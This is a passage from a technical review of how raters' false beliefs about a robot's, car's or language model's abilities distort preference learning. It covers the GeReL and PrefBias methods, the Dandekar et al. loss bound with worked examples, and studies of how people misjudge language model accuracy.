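| GeReL | 12.17 / 12.61 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.11 / 0.23 |
| SERD variant | 16.43 / 17.62 | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.63 |
| GeReL− | 26.72 / 23.96 | 0.56 / 0.91 | 1.46 / 1.43 |
| MaxEnt-IRL | 23.32 / 28.02 | 0.56 / 0.91 | 1.68 / 1.55 |

Lower is better throughout. The reward and belief columns give the distance between the estimated and true values, and the last column gives the divergence between the estimated policy and the one the rater had in mind.

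The two methods that assumed correct beliefs learned reversed preferences. A rater who wants the robot to reach the top of the grid but thinks "down" moves it up will give high marks when the robot chooses "down". An algorithm that assumes the rater knows what "down" does then concludes that the goal is at the bottom. GeReL and the SERD variant both got the pattern of rewards right. But GeReL's reward error was about half that of the methods that reversed the preferences, so it recovered the belief much more precisely than the size of the rewards.

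The test favoured GeReL, because Gong and Zhang simulated the ratings with the kind of rater it assumes. They attribute SERD's larger errors to the smoothed maximum it uses in planning, and SERD might have done better if the simulated raters had planned that way too. The simulated raters also kept their false belief through every run, whereas a person who thought "down" moved the robot up would see it go down and soon realise the mistake.

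### Two coffee robots

For the user study, Gong and Zhang used a robot that buys coffee at a café and takes it to someone in an office. If it rains, the robot can get wet or use an umbrella, but it may spill the coffee while holding both the umbrella and the cup. One group of people saw a humanoid robot and the other saw a "mobile" robot. Both robots performed the same runs, but the researchers expected a robot's appearance to affect what people thought it could do, as work on form-function attribution bias would suggest. They set up the simulation so that the humanoid was less likely to spill coffee while using the umbrella.

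The study recruited 20 people per robot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It excluded anyone who finished in under three minutes or failed to give the lowest rating to a run of random actions, which left 12 per robot. After reading the instructions but before seeing any runs, participants answered two questions on a 5-point scale.

| Question | Mobile robot | Humanoid | p-value |
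|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is the robot to spill the coffee while using an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot being wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

People thought the umbrella was riskier for the humanoid, which was the opposite of the true spill rates. They also cared more about keeping the humanoid dry.

Each person then rated seven runs (eight, according to Gong's later dissertation). The researchers kept the number small so that people would not learn too much about the robot from the runs. The humanoid got low ratings when it went out in the rain without an umbrella or carried one in the sun, while fewer of the mobile robot's runs got low ratings.

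Gong and Zhang ran GeReL and GeReL− on each person's ratings. GeReL generally inferred that people thought the humanoid was more likely to spill than the mobile robot, and that they cared more about keeping the humanoid dry, in line with the survey answers. GeReL− wrongly inferred that people cared more about keeping the mobile robot dry.

An example with invented numbers shows how this reversal might happen. Suppose raters give a spill a penalty of 10 points, and the umbrella really causes a spill 40% of the time for the mobile robot and 10% of the time for the humanoid. In each group, a typical rater is equally happy to see the robot use the umbrella or get wet. An algorithm that assumes raters know the true rates will conclude that the penalty for getting wet is 4 points for the mobile robot and 1 point for the humanoid. But if raters believe the rates are 20% for the mobile robot and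 40% for the humanoid, their actual penalties are 2 points and 4 points. The algorithm gets the order backwards because it uses the true spill rates instead of the rates raters believed.

### Weaknesses of the coffee study

The differences between the groups are based on very few answers. On the spill question, the 12 scores for the humanoid add up to 8 points more than the 12 scores for the mobile robot. If the p-value came from an ordinary two-sided t-test, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.3 points on the 5-point scale. Changing one person's answer by one point could raise the p-value above the usual cutoff of 0.05. With the standard correction for asking two questions, which lowers the cutoff to 0.025, neither result would be significant.

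A more basic problem is that the robot's appearance changed people's preferences as well as their beliefs. A cleaner experiment would show everyone the same robot and tell only some of them that it spills coffee easily. Any difference in the ratings would then come from the belief, and a good algorithm should infer the same preferences for both groups. In the coffee study, the survey suggests that the preferences differed too, so the only check on GeReL's answer is one survey question per person.

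This question may not measure a preference. People may have cared more about a wet humanoid because they thought water would damage it, which is a belief about what the robot can withstand. *What Do You Want Me To Do?* (Gong, 2022), the dissertation that retells the coffee study, gives a similar example. A user wants a waterproof delivery robot to stay under cover because they wrongly think rain will harm it, and Gong treats this as a false belief that the algorithm should account for. By that standard, some of the concern about the wet humanoid may also have been mistaken, and GeReL would be wrong to count that part as a goal.

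The agreement between GeReL and the survey is also less impressive than it sounds, because GeReL only had to get the direction of two differences right, and random guessing would do that one time in four. Gong and Zhang report no statistical test of the differences it inferred. Each person's estimate came from only seven ratings, so the prior probably influenced it a lot. The survey may also have contributed to the agreement, since it drew people's attention to spills and wetness just before they started rating.

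The raters were wrong about the humanoid only because the researchers had decided that it would spill less. Nobody told the raters this, and they could reasonably guess that a machine on legs would have more trouble carrying coffee and an umbrella. If the researchers had chosen the opposite rule, the same answers would have led to the right conclusion. The study therefore shows that appearance can affect beliefs about a robot, but not how often such beliefs are wrong about real machines.

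Another limitation is that different combinations of goals and beliefs can explain the same ratings. Gong and Zhang argue that a well-known impossibility result does not rule out their approach, because they assume a fixed formula for how people turn goals and beliefs into ratings, but they acknowledge that the ambiguity remains.

### From ratings to comparisons

No one appears to have repeated the coffee study with new raters. Gong's dissertation extends the idea from ratings to the pairwise comparisons used in most RLHF, with a method called PrefBias. It scores a clip as

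Σ r + Σ log P(next state | state, action)

where r is the reward at each step and P is the probability the rater would have given to what happened next. The difference between two clips' scores then goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. If P is always 1, the second sum is zero and only the partial return is left. But if the robot does something that the rater thought had a 1% chance, the clip loses 4.6 points.

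This penalty applies equally to good and bad surprises, so a robot that succeeds at something the rater thought almost impossible is penalized as much as one that fails at something the rater thought it would almost certainly do. That is hard to reconcile with Komatsu and Yamada's finding that players liked a robot more when it did better than they expected.

Gong tested PrefBias on five simulated tasks, again with simulated raters. In one, a robot could reach its goal through an icy corridor, which it handled well, or a sandy one, where it could get stuck. The rater believed ice was the problem and sand was safe. A standard preference-learning method sent the robot through the sand. After 800 comparisons, PrefBias sent it over the ice and did as well as a robot trained on the true reward. In a version of Lunar Lander with a wind the rater did not know about, neither method matched training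 on the true reward.

PrefBias did better when it started by assuming that the rater's beliefs were close to the truth than when it started from random beliefs. Reddy and colleagues found something similar when they sometimes restricted the inferred beliefs to outcomes that the real controls could produce. This helped when the user was confused in the same way everywhere, but gave mixed results when the confusion varied from square to square. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which estimates a demonstrator's reward and beliefs together, goes further and treats assuming that the demonstrator's beliefs are highly accurate as an advantage. Such assumptions make the problem easier, but they are least safe when raters are badly misinformed, which is when their feedback most needs correcting.

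### Braking in sleet

The dissertation also includes a small study in which real people had a false belief about a machine. Gong asked 14 people how a self-driving car would behave if it braked on a sleety road. Of the 14, 12 expected it to slow down effectively, but in the simulation it did not. A car trained on their comparisons braked and stayed in its lane, which brought it dangerously close to the car in front.

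Here Gong's method learned a single score for how expected each behaviour was, and combined it with a reward based on what people had said mattered to them, such as keeping a safe distance. Gong did not try to separate people's goals from their beliefs, writing that the number of unknowns makes joint learning "impractical for real-world domains". The resulting car braked first and then changed lanes. Fifteen new participants gave it an average of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for the car that only braked and 5.0 for one that changed lanes immediately, even though that last car earned the highest reward under the stated priorities. The new participants may have shared the false belief about braking, so we cannot tell from their ratings which car was best.

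Later researchers have treated GeReL as a possible component of larger systems. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) deals with people who write a reward function but expect the wrong behaviour from it. It suggests GeReL as a way to learn what those people believe, but develops a different approach. Marklund and Van Roy also recover a goal from choices based on false beliefs. They use comparisons instead of ratings, and the people are again simulated.

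All of Gong's methods assume that a rater's beliefs stay the same. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) instead models a person whose beliefs can change continuously while they interact with a robot, which seems closer to ordinary rating work. A rater may keep a false belief about umbrellas through seven short runs, but someone who rates hundreds of runs will see how often the coffee spills, and their later ratings may reflect a different belief from their earlier ones.

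## The self-driving car study: beliefs about skill change preferences

The two coffee robots looked different, and this affected what people wanted as well as what they believed. Dandekar and colleagues tried to change beliefs more directly by showing people videos of self-driving cars before asking them to choose between different ways of driving. They also proposed a formula for how beliefs enter preferences, worked out a limit on the damage a false belief can do, and tested the idea on simulated raters. A revised version of their work appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

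### Putting the belief into the formula

Bradley Knox worked on both the regret model and the new one, which keeps the shape of the formula but replaces the best possible policy with the one the rater thinks the agent will follow:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = logistic(Σ₁ A_B − Σ₂ A_B)

B is the rater's capability belief, and A_B is the advantage each action would have if B were true. If the rater believes the agent is perfect, then A_B = A*, and this model reduces to the regret model.

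If each clip shows a single action taken from the same starting point, the value of that starting point cancels out of the formula. The choice then depends only on the difference in Q_B, the value of each action, between the two clips.

Dandekar and colleagues define a rater's ideal belief about an agent as the one whose preferences would lead training to the best result. This belief need not match what the agent can do now. The vacuum robot that follows the rug one time in ten should stay out of the living room today, but if it could learn to follow the rug reliably, a rater who judged it only on its current skill would never let it practise.

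Agent-labeler disagreement is the gap between the value a rater's belief gives an action and the value the ideal belief would give it:

δ(s, a) = |Q_B(s, a) − Q_I(s, a)|

where I stands for the ideal belief. It is measured in points of reward, so it combines how wrong the rater is about the agent with how much is at stake. A rater can be badly wrong about a car's parking and still have a small disagreement, if a poor parking job costs little.

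### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose a car is stuck behind a slow lorry. It can stay there, which is worth 0, or try to overtake, which is worth +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The rater thinks the car succeeds 90% of the time, but the true rate is 40%, and training will not improve it.

The rater believes overtaking is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = +0.8. Its real value is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, which is 1.0 point lower. The rater prefers overtaking with a probability of 69%, compared with 45% for a rater with the ideal belief. A car that learns to do what raters favour will overtake and lose an average of 0.2 points each time.

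The table shows what happens with other beliefs about the same car.

| Believed success rate | Believed value of overtaking | Disagreement | Chance the rater prefers overtaking | Average loss after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (correct) | −0.20 | 0 | 45% | 0 |
| 49% | −0.02 | 0.18 | 49.5% | 0 |
| 51% | +0.02 | 0.22 | 50.5% | 0.2 |
| 70% | +0.40 | 0.60 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 90% | +0.80 | 1.00 | 69% | 0.2 |

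The loss jumps from 0 to 0.2 as the rater's belief crosses 50%, and stays at 0.2 however overconfident the rater becomes. So a fairly large mistake can be harmless if it doesn't change which action the rater ranks higher. But when the two actions are close in value, even a small mistake can change the ranking and do as much damage as a large one.

Underestimating the car can lead to a larger loss. If the car really succeeds 80% of the time, overtaking is worth +0.6. A rater who thinks it succeeds 30% of the time values overtaking at −0.4 and teaches the car to stay behind the lorry. The rater's estimate is again off by 1.0 point, but the loss is now 0.6.

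The table assumes that the car always takes the action raters favour. In language model training, a penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how closely the model follows the raters. If the starting model overtakes half the time and β, the weight of the penalty, is 1, feedback from the overconfident rater produces a car that overtakes 69% of the time, and feedback from the correct rater produces one that overtakes 45% of the time. The average losses are 0.14 and 0.09, so the false belief adds 0.05. With β at 0.1, the cars overtake almost 100% and 12% of the time, and the false belief adds about 0.18. A weaker penalty lets training follow the raters more closely, which reduces the loss if they are right but increases it if they are wrong.

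### A limit on the damage

A real agent makes many choices in a row, and one false belief can affect all of them. Dandekar and colleagues prove a bound on the total:

lost return ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

The lost return is the return of the policy that ideal ratings would have produced minus the return of the trained policy. γ is the discount factor on later rewards. With a disagreement of 0.2 points, the bound is 2 points if γ is 0.9 and 20 points if γ is 0.99.

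The reasoning has two parts. One limits the cost of a single bad choice, and the other adds up the costs over time.

Suppose the rater misjudges only one action, b, and overvalues it by δ. The ideal choice in that situation is a. A trained agent picks b only if it looks at least as good to the rater:

Q_B(b) ≥ Q_B(a)

The rater values a correctly and overvalues b by at most δ, so the true value of a can exceed that of b by at most δ. The same argument works if the rater undervalues a and is right about b.

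To add up the costs, imagine that the trained agent drives for one step and the ideal policy then takes over. This costs at most δ compared with letting the ideal policy drive from the start. If the trained agent keeps the wheel for a second step, the extra cost is at most γδ, because the step comes later. A third step adds at most γ²δ. If the ideal policy never takes over, the total is at most

δ × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ / (1 − γ)

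The general form of this argument is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for any two policies. Applied here, it gives

return of trained policy − return of ideal policy = 1/(1 − γ) × average of A_I

where A_I is the advantage of each action measured against the ideal policy, and the average covers the actions the trained agent takes in the situations it reaches. If none of those advantages is below −δ, the bound follows.

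An agent can lose as much as the bound allows. Suppose each attempt to overtake loses 0.2 points on average and always leaves the car back behind the lorry. A rater who thinks an attempt loses nothing sees no difference between trying and staying behind the lorry forever. If the car breaks this tie by trying, it will try forever. When γ is 0.9, it will lose 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 and so on, which adds up to 2 points, equal to the bound.

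Usually, though, the bound is far too pessimistic. Suppose the car meets a new lorry at every step and tries to overtake it. It succeeds 40% of the time, but the rater expects 90%. The rater therefore expects 0.8 points at every step, worth 8 in total. Under the ideal belief, one attempt followed by sensible driving is worth −0.2. The disagreement is 8.2, so the bound is 82 points, but a car that tries to overtake at every opportunity loses only 2. The bound is too large because the disagreement already includes the rater's error about the future, and dividing by 1 − γ counts that error again.

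### Two steps in the proof

The published proof moves from the values under the ideal belief to the trained policy's own values, but the two differ. The ideal values assume good behaviour from the next step onwards, while the trained policy's values include its future mistakes.

The car that keeps falling back behind the lorry shows how much the two sets of values can differ. An attempt is worth −0.2 under the ideal belief, since the car would try once and then give up, but −2 under the trained policy, since the car will never give up. Staying put is worth 0 either way. The gap between the two actions is therefore 0.2 under the ideal belief and 2 under the trained policy, and a limit on the smaller gap does not directly limit the larger one.

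The result still holds, because the argument above, in which the ideal policy takes over after one step, then two, then three, uses the ideal values throughout and reaches the same bound. It does require those values to be the returns the ideal policy would actually earn, and training to follow the raters' preferences perfectly.

Dandekar and colleagues' other step, extending the theorem from one misjudged action to several, is more problematic. They put the largest disagreement into the same formula, which works if the rater misjudges at most one action in any situation. If the rater misjudges two actions in the same situation, the errors can add up.

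When there is a single choice with no future, γ is 0 and the bound is just δ. Staying behind the lorry is actually worth 0, but the rater thinks the car is poor at keeping its distance and values staying at −0.2. Overtaking succeeds 31% of the time, so it is worth −0.38, but the rater thinks it succeeds 41% of the time and values it at −0.18. Neither value is off by more than 0.2. But the rater slightly prefers overtaking, so the car loses 0.38 points, almost twice the largest disagreement.

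Reinforcement learning researchers had already studied this problem in agents whose value estimates come from a computer program rather than a rater. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that if every estimated action value is within ε of the truth, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 is needed because the agent can underestimate the best action by ε and overestimate a bad one by ε. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) uses the same bound. For raters with several false beliefs, the safe version of the theorem therefore has twice the published bound, but small disagreements still limit the loss.

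### What the bound leaves out

Nobody could calculate the bound for a real group of raters. Singh and Yee note that their own bound has this problem because the size of the error depends on the true optimal values, which the agent is trying to learn. Here, the calculation would also require measuring the values in a rater's head. A developer can still use the theory to decide where to look for problems, such as in choices where the stakes are high and raters disagree with engineers about what the system can do.

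The largest disagreement is also a crude summary. The performance difference lemma averages over the situations the agent reaches, so a false belief about a rare situation lowers performance only a little. If chances to overtake make up 1% of the car's discounted driving time, a disagreement of 0.2 lowers performance by at most 0.02 points when γ is 0.9, rather than 2.

But the false belief can change which situations the trained agent reaches, and those are the situations that count. For example, the owner who doesn't know about the hardwood problem teaches the vacuum robot to spend more time on hardwood. So how often the problem came up before training may not reliably predict how often it comes up afterwards.

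Some disagreements, even very large ones, do not distort a rater's preferences. Suppose a rater thinks the car will crash at the next junction whatever it does now. This belief lowers the value of staying and of overtaking by the same amount, so the rater's choice between them stays the same.

Singh and Yee warn that a small loss in discounted return does not always mean the agent nearly succeeded. If γ is low enough and the goal is far away, an agent that never reaches the goal can earn almost as much as one that takes the best route there. A delivery robot could therefore have a small bound on its loss and still never deliver anything.

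### Simulated raters on a grid

Dandekar and colleagues also ran an experiment in a gridworld, a board of squares that a simulated agent moves across. They varied how noisy the agent was and what the simulated raters believed about it, then compared the policies that resulted from the raters' preferences.

In three of the four conditions, raters whose beliefs matched the agent produced the best results. In the other, which had 10% noise, raters who assumed a perfect agent did best. Some of the differences were small. Dandekar and colleagues conclude only that it is often a mistake for raters to assume the agent is perfect, which is about as much as the results support.

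Unsurprisingly, a false belief did little harm at 10% noise. Suppose an agent can walk past a pit or take a detour. The direct route saves 4 points but includes four steps beside the pit, and falling in loses 20 points. Noise replaces some of the agent's moves with random ones, and each random move beside the pit has a one in four chance of sending the agent in.

| Noise | Chance of falling in | Expected cost of falls | Better route | Loss if raters assume a perfect agent |
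|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.9 | Direct | 0 |
| 20% | 19% | 3.7 | Direct | 0 |
| 30% | 27% | 5.4 | Detour | 1.4 |
| 40% | 34% | 6.9 | Detour | 2.9 |

At 10% noise, both kinds of rater prefer the direct route, so the false belief does no harm and could even help. Raters who assume a perfect agent see the direct route ahead by 4 points and choose it 98% of the time, while raters who know about the noise see a lead of only 2.1 points and choose it 89% of the time. The first group's choices are more consistent, so they may be easier to learn from when the number of comparisons is limited. This could explain why the perfect-agent belief did better in the gridworld, though differences this small could also be due to chance.

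The advantage would disappear with enough data, because the knowledgeable raters also favour the right route. At 30% noise, more data would not help the other group, because an agent trained on their preferences would still go past the pit.

Simulated raters follow whatever formula the researchers give them, so the gridworld can only show what would happen if people's beliefs shaped their preferences in this way. Testing whether beliefs do have this effect requires real people.

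### What people saw before they chose

In the human study, one group watched videos meant to raise their opinion of self-driving cars, a second watched videos meant to lower it, including some of crashes, and a third was the control group. Each participant then compared 15 pairs of driving behaviours. If the theory is right, people who think a car is skilled should be more willing to see it take a risk, just as the rater who expected a 90% success rate was happy for the car to overtake.

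Of the 259 participants, 138 remained in the analysis, which used only the answers people were extremely confident about. The two groups that had watched opposing videos differed in their preferences (p = 0.015), and the discouraged group tended to prefer caution. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

The difference between the two groups was moderate, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Cliff's delta is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the first group scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the second, minus the chance that the first person scores lower. With no ties, 0.31 means that the person who had watched the encouraging videos would be bolder in about 66% of such pairs, and the person who had just watched crashes would be bolder in about 34%.

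The estimate is also imprecise. If the three groups were about the same size, each had around 46 people, and the true delta could plausibly be anywhere from less than 0.1 to more than 0.5. The result is barely significant after the standard correction for comparing three pairs of groups, which lowers the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.017.

The lack of a difference from the control group is weaker evidence than it may seem. If each kind of video contributed half of the effect, each group would differ from the control group by a delta of about 0.15, and a study of this size would detect a difference that small only about one time in four. A reliable test would need more than 200 people in each group. So we can't tell whether the encouraging videos made people bolder, the discouraging ones made them more cautious, or both.

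### The trouble with keeping only confident answers

Removing half-hearted answers makes sense if people who don't care about a choice answer more or less at random. But participants answered after watching the videos, which could have affected their confidence as well as their preferences.

Suppose the videos don't affect which option people choose, and half of the answers in each group favour the cautious one. Suppose also that people who watched crashes are extremely confident about 60% of their cautious answers and 30% of their risky ones, while people who watched the encouraging videos are extremely confident about 45% of each kind. Of the answers that remain after filtering for extreme confidence, 67% are cautious in the crash group and 50% in the other, even though both groups made the same choices.

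Such a shift could still matter. In the preference model, a rater who is surer of a choice sees a bigger gap in value between the options, and stronger preferences can change what a system learns. But such a shift would be a different finding from people switching from one option to the other.

Dropping 121 people raises a similar concern. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but exclusions may undo this if the reasons for them are more common in one group than another. For example, people who find crash videos upsetting might pay less attention afterwards and be excluded, leaving that group unusually calm about crashes.

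We also can't tell from the preferences which group was right, because that depends on the car's actual skill. In the lorry example, cautious ratings improve a car that succeeds 40% of the time but hold back one that succeeds 80% of the time.

### Fear of crashes or doubts about the car?

Dandekar and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that beliefs about capability affect preferences, and they advise developers to make sure raters have accurate beliefs before they start. But a video of a crash both lowers people's opinion of the car and reminds them how terrible crashes are. A person could keep the same opinion of the car's skill after watching it but care more about avoiding danger.

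In the lorry example, this would change the −1 for a failed attempt but not the 90% chance of success. A rater who still expects a 90% success rate, but now feels that failure is 11 times as bad as success is good, values overtaking at 0.9 − 0.1 × 11 = −0.2. A rater who expects 40% and weighs success and failure equally gives it the same value, so the two would choose to overtake equally often. But telling them the car's true success rate would help only the rater who has it wrong. The other rater's preferences may even be the better guide to what people want, if most of us normally give too little thought to crashes.

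A larger experiment on Dutch cyclists gives some support to the capability explanation. Vlakveld, van der Kint and Hagenzieker (2020), in *Cyclists’ intentions to yield for automated cars at intersections*, showed 1,009 people an introductory video that was positive, neutral or negative about automated vehicles. They then watched 15 animations from a cyclist's point of view, in which a car approached a junction where the cyclist had right of way. Each animation stopped just before someone would have to brake, and participants said whether they would slow down or carry on. The car was traditional, automated, or automated with a green "GO" sign on its roof to show that it would give way.

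People who had watched the negative video gave way to both kinds of automated car more often than people who had watched the positive one. Participants who trusted technology less were also more likely to slow down for automated cars, and the link was stronger for trust in the abilities of automated vehicles than for trust in technology in general. If the videos had only made people more nervous about traffic, that would not obviously explain why trust in the vehicles' abilities mattered most.

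The result for the "GO" sign supports the same conclusion. Cyclists gave way more often to a plain automated car than to a traditional car, but less often to an automated car with the sign. A collision with either automated car would be just as bad, so the sign must have changed what people expected the car to do. That expectation is closer to a belief about the car's next move than to a belief about its general skill, but for ratings, both count as beliefs about capability.

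Still, the evidence is indirect. The cyclists were deciding what to do themselves, not how a car should drive. They answered the trust questions at the end, so people who had just slowed down several times may have reported less trust to match their behavior. The negative video about automated vehicles could also have made the danger of those vehicles in particular more vivid, without changing anyone's estimate of how often they fail.

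A further experiment could separate the two explanations by showing one group crashes caused by human drivers. Those videos would be just as frightening but would contain no information about self-driving cars. If they made people as cautious as the original crash videos did, fear would be the more likely cause. The experiment could also include choices where failure is merely annoying, such as whether the car should try a tight parking space when it might have to give up. Doubts about the car's skill should make people less keen for it to try, while fear of crashes should make little difference.

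## What people think a language model can do

The videos of self-driving cars changed people's preferences, but nobody checked whether people's beliefs about the cars were accurate. This is easier to check with language models, because researchers can ask people which questions a model will get right and then give the model the same questions. The studies below measured people's beliefs, but none used their answers to train the models they were judging. The studies therefore show how wrong a rater's beliefs about a language model can be, but not how much those mistaken beliefs change preference labels.

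### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people judge a model's wider abilities from a single answer. They call this the human generalization function. It takes a question, a model's answer to it and a second question, and returns how likely a person then thinks the model is to answer the second question correctly.

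In their survey, a person first estimated how likely a language model was to answer question x correctly. The person then saw how a model had answered another question, x′, and could revise the estimate. The researchers recorded the change in belief:

Δ = b(x | x′) − b(x)

where b(x) is the first estimate and b(x | x′) the second. They never named the model. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles.

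Most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's beliefs, so Vafa and colleagues ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from those it picked. In a final round, at least eight people judged each of 492 further pairs, which were used as the test set. The full dataset has 18,972 examples.

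The fitted function averages the predictions of five copies of BERT. Each copy takes the two questions and whether the model answered x′ correctly, and estimates the probability that a person's belief about x will change. Given one test pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, the function ranks the first higher 81% of the time. A formula that uses only whether the answer to x′ was right does so 60% of the time, and GPT-4 with ten examples does so 64% of the time. The 81% probably overstates the function's accuracy, because the researchers picked test pairs that an earlier BERT had rated as very likely or very unlikely to change beliefs, which left out the borderline cases.

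The function predicts that wrong answers change people's beliefs more often than right ones do, 46% of the time versus 32% on random pairs. But right answers can also mislead people. Those who saw Llama-2 70B, one of Meta's models, correctly work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong. The model also tracked players swapping positions in a soccer match but failed a second puzzle with almost the same wording.

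### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance by the questions people choose to give it:

performance = Σ h(x | f) × t(x)

Here t(x) is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h(x | f) is the share of people's questions to f that are x. An ordinary benchmark fixes these shares in advance, so a model that correctly answers every question another model does, plus some others, cannot score lower. When people choose the questions, the shares depend on what they believe about each model, so the better model can score lower.

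Suppose a user has 100 arithmetic questions and 100 calculus questions. Models A and B can both answer all of the arithmetic questions correctly. A can't answer any of the calculus questions, and B can answer 40 of them. The user tries each model on one calculus question. A fails, so the user gives it only the arithmetic questions, and it gets all 100 right. B happens to succeed, which leaves the user 95% sure that it can do calculus, so the user gives B all 200 questions. It gets 140 right, or 70%.

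How much this matters depends on the cost of a mistake. The table counts each right answer as 1 point.

| Cost of a wrong answer | A, arithmetic only | B, both subjects | B, arithmetic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| 1 point | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 9 points | 100 | −400 | 100 |

When a mistake loses 9 points, the user should give the model a question only if the chance of a right answer is at least 90%. This user is 95% sure, so the decision is sensible given the belief. A user who knew that B gets 40% of calculus questions right would never do worse with B than with A. Someone with the same false belief that B can do calculus will probably also rate it lower for declining a calculus problem.

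Vafa and colleagues looked for this reversal in eight real models, using BERT's predictions in place of people. They scored how well the predicted belief b matched each model's answers:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the cost of a mistake. They then rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, for users who need to be 50% sure before they rely on a model. For users who need to be 99% sure, it had the worst score, 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

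This is weak evidence for a reversal in practice. At the 99% threshold, the scores depend almost entirely on questions the model gets wrong. They imply that people would give both models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, with a gap of about two points between them. Each score comes from only 500 sampled pairs, so chance could explain a gap that small. The rescaling also gives a model almost no credit for making fewer mistakes, though fewer mistakes would reduce the harm in real use. The evidence is stronger that people were far too hopeful about the questions that all of these models got wrong.

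### Human difficulty, applied to machines

It is natural to expect an AI that can do calculus to be able to add, because a person who can do calculus nearly always can. In lab experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people project human difficulty onto AI, reading too much into its failures on tasks that people find easy and its successes on tasks that people find hard. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Participants also tended to overestimate the AI's performance relative to their own.

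People also expect AI to choose as humans would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. Their average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. A rater who makes this mistake may misjudge how a model will continue from a given point.

In other ways, people treat machines differently from humans. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people saw identical sequences of successes and failures and were told that the source was an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A good record raised people's expectations most when they thought the source was human. So people may become too confident about an AI's other abilities after one impressive answer, but a long run of success at a single task may persuade them less when it comes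 from an AI than when it comes from a person.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats overestimates and underestimates of AI separately. It suggests that good benchmark results can lead people to expect too much on untested tasks, and cites experiments in which people turned against a forecasting algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when it beat a human. Experiments that report only an average error can miss both kinds of error. If raters overestimate a model by 20 points on half of its tasks and underestimate it by 20 points on the rest, the average error is zero even though every belief is wrong.

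### Confidence on the page and in the model

Most people know that chatbots make mistakes. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the US, described in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. But to rate an answer, a person needs to know whether that particular answer is wrong.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can tell how likely a language model's answers are to be correct. In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The questions were either multiple-choice, on academic and professional subjects, or short trivia. For comparison, the researchers extracted the model's internal confidence,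 which is the probability it gave to its chosen answer or, for trivia, to the statement that its answer was true.

The models' internal confidence was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen incorrect one 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. For people's estimates, the figure was only 59% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The models had information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey to readers.

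People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, which lowered their accuracy to 50% and 55%. A participant who knew how accurate the models were on typical questions could therefore have guessed too high. The choice of questions would not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

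In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" and more confident when it was longer. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The extra words did not help people spot mistakes. People ranked right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations, and 57% of the time when they saw only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence.

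The gap narrowed when the researchers analysed only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions got no more accurate, perhaps because few knew enough to find a better answer. A model's confidence can also be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident about whether it would succeed at a task, so a reader who believed its forecasts would be overconfident too. Several models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps.

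### The same chatbot, described differently

What people are told about a chatbot beforehand can change how they judge it. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and co-authors, 2023) tested this with a chatbot for mental health support. According to MIT News, some participants heard beforehand that the chatbot was empathetic, some heard that it was manipulative, and others got a neutral description. The descriptions changed how trustworthy, empathetic and effective people found the same chatbot.

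Half the participants used GPT-3 and half used ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. According to AFP (2023), the descriptions had a much stronger effect with GPT-3, although people who had heard good things about ELIZA still generally found it trustworthy. The effect may have been stronger with GPT-3 because it adapts more to its user. Someone who expects empathy may write more warmly and get warmer replies, which would seem to confirm the description.

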